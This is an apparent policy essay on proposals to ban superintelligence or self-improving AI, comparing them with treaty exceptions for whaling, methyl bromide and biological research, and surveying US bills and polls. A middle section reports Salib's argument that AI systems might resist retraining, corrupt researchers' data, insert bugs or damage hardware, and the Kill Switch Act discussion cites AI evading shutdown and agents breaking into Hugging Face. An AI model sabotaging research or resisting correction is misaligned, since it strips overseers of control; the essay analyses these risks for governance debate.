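Under the draft, users would lose future models more than present ones. The building supplier could keep its assistant and teach it new procedures, but could not expect a much more capable model next year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs would grow over the decades the agreement might last.

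A full ban would also take away the assistant's ability to learn. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists up-to-date knowledge, adaptation to changing situations and personalisation among the possible benefits of continual learning. Users would have to repeat their instructions or wait for a new version. A developer that found a dangerous fault in a released model could not correct it by further training.

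The full ban has one advantage, which is that it would cover updates far too small to exceed a FLOP limit. In such an update, a malicious user could teach a model something harmful, or the model could accidentally lose some of its safety training. But on its own, a full ban would let a laboratory train a vastly more powerful model, provided the model stopped learning at release. Advocates might still demand a full ban in the hope of making a FLOP limit look moderate, but MIRI's reasons support limits on training and research much better than a ban on every assistant that learns.

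### PauseAI's narrower demand

PauseAI's pause would stop only the training of the most powerful general AI systems, whereas MIRI's agreement would limit training well below that level and restrict research too. A building supplier whose assistant ran on a small or specialised model would therefore be largely unaffected by the pause. Customers of the leading laboratories might be affected, depending on whether the pause counted a powerful system's daily learning as further training. It probably should, since a laboratory could otherwise release a model the day before the pause and keep training it through its users.

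*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, also proposes compute thresholds for deciding which systems to stop. Regulators could revise the thresholds quickly, which would help as algorithms improve. But even a lower threshold would not cover a model that learns a little every day unless the regulator added up the compute used in its updates.

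### Whether AI systems would avoid improving themselves

Salib's argument could make all these proposals less urgent. Campaigners expect an AI that can improve itself to do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that the improved system might have different goals, in which case the original would have created a rival. He describes such systems as having fears and reasons, but says readers can take this as a metaphor for how the systems would act.

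In one example, engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient, learns to value casting, and competes with the original for metal. Retraining on new data could likewise change what the first AI values, so a sufficiently capable AI might have reason to resist continual learning.

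Salib thinks AI will probably recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can ensure that its successors share its goals. He predicts that progress would then level off at around human ability, at least if the AI systems had any influence over it.

A model has no say in training that its company schedules. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, or could improve AI using narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals. He calls this use of narrow systems a serious danger. Companies already direct AI systems to do AI research, as Anthropic's figures and Discovery Loop's automated cycles show. These systems may not yet be the kind of goal-seeking AI that Salib has in mind. But he notes that even GPT-4 could explain the risk, and later models still do AI research.

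Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware to stop them building something more capable. Such resistance would not be very reassuring, because a system willing to do that might also resist the retraining meant to correct a bad lesson.

Salib wants governments to pay more attention to other dangers from AI, and does not present his argument as a reason to avoid regulation. His argument weakens the case for a rule that covers only AI systems that choose to improve themselves, since that may be the least likely form of improvement. MIRI's limits would apply whether a person or an AI system started the training.

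## What exceptions did to earlier bans

ControlAI's 2024 plan would forbid AI from having a "major role" in improving AI but permit minor help. A critic objected almost at once, arguing in October 2024 that the line between the two would be either too strict to apply or too weak to matter.

The critic's example was a short program that tries many combinations of training settings and keeps the one that works best. It is trivial to write, yet better settings can noticeably improve a model. Many programmers also let an AI write a function that they could have written more slowly themselves, and then correct it. It is unclear how much time the AI must save before its help counts as major. AI companies would also interpret "minor" help as broadly as they could, because research is their main business.

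The critic repeated the objection in the online discussion of Miotti and colleagues' plan. One of the plan's authors answered that the rule applies only to found systems and so does not affect most innocuous software. The critic replied that it still covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Neither settled what counts as a major role.

The objection is strongest if legislators draw the line once and then leave companies to interpret it. Earlier bans have also relied on vague words, such as "scientific", "critical" and "peaceful", with very different results.

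### Scientific permits for whaling

The moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985/86 season, but the 1946 whaling convention already contained an exception. Article VIII, quoted in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), lets a member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". An international scientific committee comments on each proposal, but the government decides whether to grant the permit. Permit holders may also sell the meat.

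Japan withdrew its formal objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began whaling under permit the following season. The permit catches in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* add up to 18,557 whales by 2019, of which Japan took 17,637 and Iceland, Norway and South Korea took the rest. Japan's catch grew from 273 whales in the first season to 1,243 in 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. In the 31 years before the moratorium, Japan took a total of 840 whales under permit, according to the campaign group WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. Japan's average permit catch rose from about 27 whales a year before the moratorium to about 550 a year under it.

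Iceland also used the exception. It killed about 90 whales a year under permit from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), although the commission had resolved that the products should go mainly to local consumption.

Even so, the moratorium achieved a good deal. In 1986/87 Japan and the Soviet Union, which had both objected to it, caught 4,969 whales in the Antarctic. The permit hunt there never took more than 866 in a season, about a sixth as many.

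In 2010 Australia took Japan to court over JARPA II, its second Antarctic whaling programme. Japan had launched it in 2005, before the scientific committee finished reviewing the first. The new programme had no end date and aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as before, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on other methods. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists several, including satellite tags, small tissue samples and underwater microphones. Catches also fell far short of the plan, with only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks taken in nine seasons.

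The judges declined to define scientific research but refused to let Japan alone decide whether the hunt qualified. They asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims. On 31 March 2014 they ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes the same ruling as accepting that the work could "broadly be characterized as scientific research". Japan had to revoke the permits.

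Japan stopped Antarctic whaling for one season, then started a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the hunts. That programme killed 1,337 whales in four seasons. The whaling commission later tried to put scientific permits under a standing committee on which the applicant country would only be an observer. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* quotes a campaign group's consultant, who doubted this would change much because the commission "doesn't have any teeth".

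Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Tokyo Foundation notes that by leaving, Japan lost its protected right to hunt whales for research on the high seas. Japan caught 307 whales in 2020, down from 640 in 2018, when it was still hunting under the convention's research exception.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers used to clear soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to end production by 2005, except for "critical uses". According to NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, governments and observers in 1997 expected these exceptions to be very small.

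EPA's *Methyl Bromide* explains that growers in the United States applied to the agency every year. The American government decided which uses to nominate, an international technical committee assessed the nominations, and the treaty's member governments voted on a tonnage for each use. Applicants had to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market, that no feasible substitute existed, and that somebody was working on one. The word "critical" is no more precise than "major", but applicants had to repeatedly defend their interpretation of it to people outside their industry.

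The exception was large at first. American industry produced about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the member governments authorised about 9,550 tonnes for American critical uses. That was 37 per cent of the baseline, while the limit on production in 2004 had been 30 per cent. Part of the 2005 amount came from existing stocks, but campaigners had reason to call the exemption a loophole, as the Pesticide Action Network did in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*.

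The American authorisation for methyl bromide then fell to about 3,230 tonnes for 2010 and 235 tonnes for 2016, when it covered only strawberries and dry-cured ham. The United States requested no more after that. A few countries kept requesting small amounts, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows that reviews were continuing 19 years after the deadline.

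Substitutes made the cuts possible. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), chemical companies had said they could not foresee effective replacements for every use in the near term. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* now reports viable alternatives for nearly all infested buildings and stored goods, including most critical uses since 2005. The annual review probably helped, because growers who expect a smaller allowance next year have a reason to try alternatives.

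The same treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine treatments, which stop pests from crossing borders with cargo. Governments report these uses, but the treaty sets no limit on the tonnage, and members do not vote on it each year. Worldwide quarantine use has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, which is now far more than all the critical uses combined.

### Peaceful purposes in the Biological Weapons Convention

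The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Article I, reproduced by the National Academies, bars countries from ever developing or keeping biological agents unless peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease, justify both the type and the quantity. Some exception was unavoidable because researchers need live agents to make vaccines. But the text sets no numerical limits, so in practice each country decides for itself how much of an agent such as anthrax it can justify keeping.

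Equipment caused a similar difficulty. When one country reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered, the United States objected that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they had no other use or were intended for weapons. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says that few items would meet these criteria. The same fermenter, for example, can produce either a vaccine or a weapon.

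The convention has no inspectors. According to NTI, members promise to consult one another and to cooperate with any investigation the UN Security Council starts. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Security Council and was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty.

The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme despite joining the Biological Weapons Convention, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that peaceful purposes could not justify the size and scope of the Soviet work. The evidence was disputed until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed for twenty years (Paris, 2002). Negotiations on adding inspections to the convention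 collapsed in 2001.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence against exceptions than it looks, because a government willing to hide an entire weapons industry would probably have broken an absolute ban too. The exception gave Soviet officials an innocent explanation for laboratories that outsiders could see, but the lack of inspections mattered more.

### What separated the exceptions

| Exception | Limit in the text | Who decided | Change over time | Substitutes |
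|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling permits | Purpose | The whalers' own government | Grew until 2005, then fell | Non-lethal methods for some data |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | Purpose and a yearly tonnage | All member governments, after technical review | Fell by more than 97 per cent in the US | For most uses, after some years |
| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Purpose | Each government | Changed little | For some uses |
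| Peaceful biological work | Purpose, and quantities without figures | Each government | Unknown to outsiders | Few, for vaccine research |

The critic's dilemma describes whaling fairly well. The permits allowed almost anything that a government called research, and the limits became stricter only when a court intervened. The exception for critical uses is a counterexample. It was far too weak in 2005, but outsiders tightened it almost every year without ever defining it precisely.

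In the two cases where purpose was the only real limit, the judges and the intelligence analysts eventually judged purpose by scale, because they could not observe officials' intentions directly. When a limit is written as a number, inspectors can start from scale and have much less to argue about.

Three treaties cannot prove a general rule, especially when they were chosen because their exceptions are well known. The exception that shrank had a numerical limit, outside reviewers, regular expiry and substitutes, so nobody can tell from that case alone which of these made it shrink. The quarantine exception allows a slightly better comparison, since it concerns the same chemical and the same treaty. But governments fear invasive beetles more than higher strawberry prices, and they might have protected quarantine uses under any procedure. Whaling also depended on demand for whale meat, and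 protest ships disrupted some of Japan's later hunts.

### Terms for an exception in an AI ban

With that caution, the cases suggest some terms that drafters could attach to any exception for learning:

1. An agency independent of the developers grants it. A reader of the 2024 plan made a similar suggestion about its emergency shutdown switch, which a company might be slow to use because of the cost.
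2. It covers a class of product, such as purchasing assistants. Members of the Montreal Protocol voted on strawberries, not on individual farms, and an AI agency could not review every office either.
3. It states a maximum amount of training and expires after a year.
4. Applicants must show that a safer method would not do the job, and must pay for work on finding one.
5. Models trained before the ban count towards the limit. Growers could draw on old stocks of methyl bromide, and a developer could likewise draw on old weights.
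6. The agency publishes each application, its decision and the amount of training that developers actually used.

The critic expected companies to push against any boundary. They would push against this one too, but they would have to do it in public and again the following year. The weak point is that the agency could come to see the companies it licenses as its clients. The American government, for example, both reviewed growers' applications and argued for them abroad.

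These terms would only partly replace the technical limits on what an assistant may learn. A yearly total does not show whether the assistant is learning to process invoices or to write training code.

### Personalisation, research and safety updates

Personalisation is the easiest exception to write as a number. The building supplier's nightly training takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ over 250 working days. A limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per customer per year would leave it plenty of room. But a developer with a million customers could then use

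10⁶ × 10¹⁹ = 10²⁵ FLOP

a year, which is the scale at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins. The exception therefore needs a limit for each developer as well. If that were 10²² FLOP, it would cover about 6,700 firms like the building supplier, and a developer with more customers would have to apply for more. Separate adapters are far less worrying than one model trained on everything, but the total would still matter if somebody secretly merged them.

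Written notes are the obvious substitute for changing a model's weights. An assistant can follow the rule on second signatures by reading it from a file, so a developer could not justify changing weights to teach it that rule. The developer might justify a change for a skill that is hard to teach in writing, such as spotting a forged invoice. As methods of storing and finding notes improve, the agency could reduce the allowance for weight changes, as the Montreal Protocol's members reduced theirs when growers found other pesticides.

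An exception for research would most resemble the one for scientific whaling. Nearly everything an AI laboratory does is research, and a company could describe an experiment that makes a model more capable as a study of capable models. Advocates cannot simply refuse the exception, because alignment work needs it, just as the pause on gain-of-function research needed one for urgent work on viruses. They could adapt the questions that the International Court of Justice asked about Japan's whaling program JARPA II, and ask whether the laboratory has considered a less dangerous method, how it chose the number of experiments, whether it ran as many as it planned, when the project ends, and what it has published.

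A laboratory might get permission to have AI agents train small models, in half-hour runs on one chip, to study deception. If it then used 10,000 chips for three months, an inspector could see that the scale was wrong for the stated purpose, even without understanding deception. The permit should also forbid the laboratory from selling the resulting models or using them to build others. The whaling convention allowed permit holders to sell meat, and the court held that sales alone did not disqualify a programme. Taking away the income would reduce the temptation to invent research, though the laboratory's engineers would still remember what they had learned.

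Nobody will want to oppose an exception for safety updates. If a released model starts giving users instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer should correct it the same day, without waiting for a yearly meeting. But companies could describe many updates as safety work, and an exception for a purpose everybody supports can easily become permanent, as the quarantine exception did.

The Montreal Protocol also has a useful rule for emergencies. A government may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after simply notifying the treaty's secretariat, and experts later assess whether the use met the ordinary criteria. An AI law could likewise let a developer make a small update at once, report it within days and keep a copy of the old weights. The agency would then test both versions. If the new one refused to describe nerve agents but was also clearly better at programming, the developer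 would have to explain why, and the agency could order a narrower correction. A developer that made 50 emergency updates in a year would also have to explain why it made so many.

### Where the comparison with whales and pesticides fails

A fixed FLOP limit allows more learning as algorithms improve, whereas a tonne of methyl bromide had the same effect in 2016 as in 2005. If efficiency triples every year, the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per customer would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ within three years to permit the same amount of learning. Another reader of the 2024 plan made the related complaint that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres.

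Methyl bromide became less valuable as growers found other ways to kill pests, but continual learning will probably become more valuable as it improves. Customers who depend on it may then ask for larger allowances every year, and the agency would need legal authority and political support to refuse them.

Disputes over AI would have to be resolved much faster than the whaling case, which took almost four years from Australia's application to the judgment. Japan had been running JARPA II for more than four years by the time Australia filed. If the best models improved by 15 points a year on the Epoch index, they would gain about 57 points during a case of that length. A court could still hear appeals, but the agency would need the power to stop the training in the meantime.

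AI is easier to police in one respect. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, whereas thousands of farms used methyl bromide, and large data centres are harder to hide than a fermenter. This advantage will weaken if the computing power needed to train such models keeps falling.

The most important difference between these bans and a ban on self-improving AI is how much leakage each can survive. The damage from extra whaling or methyl bromide is roughly proportional to the amount, so a treaty that stops five-sixths of a hunt prevents most of the damage. If the campaigners are right about recursive self-improvement, a single laboratory that used an exception as cover to start the loop could undo the whole ban. By that standard, even the critical-use exemption for methyl bromide would have failed, because it permitted more than a third of the old production in its first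 year and took over a decade to close. Advocates who accept this account of the danger should therefore reverse the exemption's schedule for any learning that could help to build AI, starting with very small allowances and raising them only when developers have shown that the last increase was safe.

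## Which demands win political support

By early December 2026, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had banned superintelligence or self-improving AI. Three states had passed the strongest American laws on advanced AI, but those laws still allowed companies to develop it.

| Demand | Sponsors | Outside support | Stage by early December 2026 | Effect of the November US elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
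| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause (US) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees | Introduced | Democrats won the House, but Trump can veto bills |
| Ban on superintelligence (UK) | Sobel (Labour) | ControlAI | Introduced without government support | None |
| Speed limit on AI research | None known in Congress | Anthropic | No known bill | One supporter of agreed pacing won a House seat |
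| Monitoring Act | Whitesides (Democrat), Harrigan (Republican) | Builds on the pacing letter | Introduced | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | ControlAI and other advocacy groups | In committee | Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership |
| Audits and incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Developers and safety groups support parts | In committee | Trahan has outlined changes |
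| State safety laws | Democrats | Public First, a campaign group | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois | California's sponsor won a House seat |
| Bounded learning | EU legislators, for product safety | No known campaign | In EU law, but not yet in application | None |
| Full ban on learning after release | None known | None known | No known bill | None |

The American bills with sponsors from both parties would all let developers train more capable models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The proposed ban has two progressive sponsors. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and notes that he and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centres.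 Despite this shared opposition, the ban does not yet have a known Republican sponsor.

The Democrats' victory improves the ban's prospects less than it might seem. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar wants the new House majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. But his party is divided, and when Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's pause, none answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. All the federal bills in the table lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

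### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

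The AI kill switch bill covers few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The start-ups that sell continual learning are far too small to meet these thresholds.

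The House bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) would require a company to report a serious incident within 15 days and preserve the records. The department, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, could then order the company to slow or shut down the system. Possible triggers include an AI that hides its capabilities or evades shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

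Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. An operator that earns $500 million a year from a system makes about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine would exceed that revenue. One that earns $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day and could afford the higher fine for some time.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because that attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. These limits would also exempt an unreleased model that a laboratory used to build its successor.

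The bill doesn't restrict what a system may learn. But if the government shut down the model behind the building supplier's assistant, the firm would lose the assistant even if its own adapter were harmless. The sponsors' summary in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions slowing, suspending and shutting down systems, but not the gentler option of freezing a model's weights or restoring an earlier version.

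ControlAI endorsed the bill. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said that more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI seems to be supporting the bill alongside its proposed ban, since it gave up no part of the ban in return and has likewise drafted both an emergency shutdown power and a ban in Britain. The two measures also address different dangers, since a shutdown order applies to an existing system, while a ban is meant to stop anyone from building one that might resist the order.

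ControlAI may regard the Act as a first step, but some of the legislators it needs for the next step, including the bill's sponsors, support the Act as an alternative to slowing down AI development. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". In October, Lieu and the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie rejected a slowdown and supported a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

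On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before 3 January. House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will be better placed to promote it in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

### Polls on bans, pauses and regulation

Polls from autumn 2026 put American support for stopping AI development anywhere from 30 to 68 per cent, partly because pollsters offered different alternatives.

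The highest support was in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans. Because the question combined two policies, the poll doesn't show how many respondents wanted only one of them.

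Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September, offered a choice between pausing AI development to reduce risks and continuing it. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Respondents were classified as left or right by their votes in 2024, and 58 per cent of those on the left chose a pause, compared with 44 per cent of those on the right.

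When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

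People may also oppose companies building superintelligence without wanting a criminal ban on it. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it.

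*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's autumn survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it was safe. An approach labelled "regulation like software", which sounds much lighter, was more popular than the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. Because respondents could approve each policy separately, the survey does not show which they would choose if they had to pick one.

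None of these polls asked about AI that learns from its users. The 2025 survey came closest, but its description of "expert-level AI" combined "learning entirely new skills" independently with medical diagnosis, corporate strategy and other abilities, so its results are little evidence of opinion about learning itself. When shown a list of possible risks, 59 per cent of respondents considered systems improving without human permission a good reason not to develop such AI. The figure was 69 per cent among people who knew most about current AI and 49 per cent among those who knew least. This suggests some support for a rule based on human approval, but it is little evidence of how people would view an assistant that learns to request a second signature.

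### Campaign money, the White House and China

AI investors and companies financed both sides of the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

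Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported (85 per cent) and 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent), according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

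The money mattered most in the June primary that Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. A legislator facing a difficult vote on AI may remember that race. The campaign against Bores also hurt the industry, because it mobilised safety advocates and Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

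These sums are weak evidence of support for a ban, because Public First promotes AI as well as regulation, and Anthropic, its largest known donor, opposes a pause. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety law and won a House seat with Public First's help, is closer to the advocates of a speed limit. He signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called for coordinated pacing and a framework that outsiders could verify.

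In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That question combines fear of losing control of AI with complaints about local construction and perhaps electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, a policy that a candidate can support without having a view on self-improving AI.

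Opponents of regulation also have an easier task, because they only need to stop a bill at one stage. Federal law can also limit what states regulate. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Saxena, an earlier draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models for a period of three years. That would presumably have included a state ban on self-improving AI. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter rules, but by 26 November she had not published the bill text.

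President Trump opposes the ban. In September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If that usage spreads, a law against superintelligence could sound like a law against all AI, so drafters will need a definition that doesn't depend on that term. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

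On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A good auditor could produce evidence that legislators later use, but companies can cite the accord to argue that they have already acted. None of its reported terms limits how AI systems learn or how much AI research they do.

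Competition with China is the best argument opponents of a ban have with legislators. Guthrie said a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". The public seems less worried about the race. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten chose careful development over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

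Voters can prefer caution in a poll and still punish a government that appears to have fallen behind. To address this risk, the Sanders–Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Leahy and Alfour reply that an uncontrollable system would endanger its own country first, but this argument persuades only legislators who accept their account of superintelligence.

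### Whether a ban makes smaller demands look moderate

A campaign might keep asking for an unpopular ban, hoping to make other proposals look reasonable. Researchers call this outcome a positive radical-flank effect. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments testing for the effect, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

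Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same but varied how radical the other group was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as violence or property destruction, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Giving the other group a radical agenda did not have this effect.

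That result counts against the campaign's theory. ControlAI and MIRI have a radical aim, but they pursue it by meeting politicians and publishing draft laws. The experiments give little reason to expect that demanding a ban this way will make a kill switch more popular. The experiments also measured public support for organisations, whereas a bill needs legislators' votes.

Later evidence from outside the laboratory has the same limitation. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests. Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used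 them, so a group that used disruption to help its moderate allies could damage itself.

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested how a large demand affects responses to a smaller one. They asked students to take young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17 per cent agreed. When the researchers first asked for a weekly commitment lasting two years, which everyone refused, 50 per cent agreed to the zoo trip. In a second experiment, few students agreed if a different person made the smaller request, which suggests that they were responding to the requester's concession.

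By that logic, ControlAI could gain more by asking for both measures itself than by leaving the smaller one to a moderate group. But it would have to visibly retreat from the ban, which it hasn't done. Students deciding whether to do a stranger a favour are also a poor model for a committee chair, who has to consider donors and voters.

The American events of 2026 have several possible explanations. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill six weeks before Sanders announced his ban, so the ban cannot have inspired it. ControlAI's earlier campaign might have helped, but the Hugging Face attack is a more obvious cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans after Sanders's announcement. They may have wanted a position between his ban and Trump's refusal to regulate, or they may have been responding to polls.

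### From a slogan to a withdrawn product

Support for a ban can mean agreement with a slogan, with a bill's text, or with the government removing a product. The polls mostly measure agreement with a slogan. Data for Progress published its results about two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so respondents could not have judged the full text, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years and a new cabinet department. A voter who likes "pause AI until it is safe" may not want the building supplier's nightly training to stop.

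Other surveys suggest that some people would stop supporting a ban once it took something away from them. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally. The Argument reports that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. The exception for software engineering helps campaigners because much AI research is software engineering, and a ban on automating that research would not take existing assistants away from ordinary offices.

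The Sanders–Casar proposal could lose some supporters who use AI and still keep a majority. In the 2025 survey, 46 per cent of adults used AI tools at least weekly. If that share also applied to the 68 per cent of voters who supported the proposal, about 31 per cent of all voters would be both supporters and weekly users. If half of them changed their minds, support would still be about 52 per cent. That majority might be too small to get a bill through the Senate, especially if people who lost a product cared more about the issue than those who had only expressed support in a survey.

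According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities. Politico reports that foreign governments grew wary of Washington's power over systems their countries used, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". The two products had been on the market for weeks at most. Withdrawing an assistant that had learned a firm's business over two years would probably cause far more anger, and the people affected would include customers who had told a pollster that AI was moving too fast.
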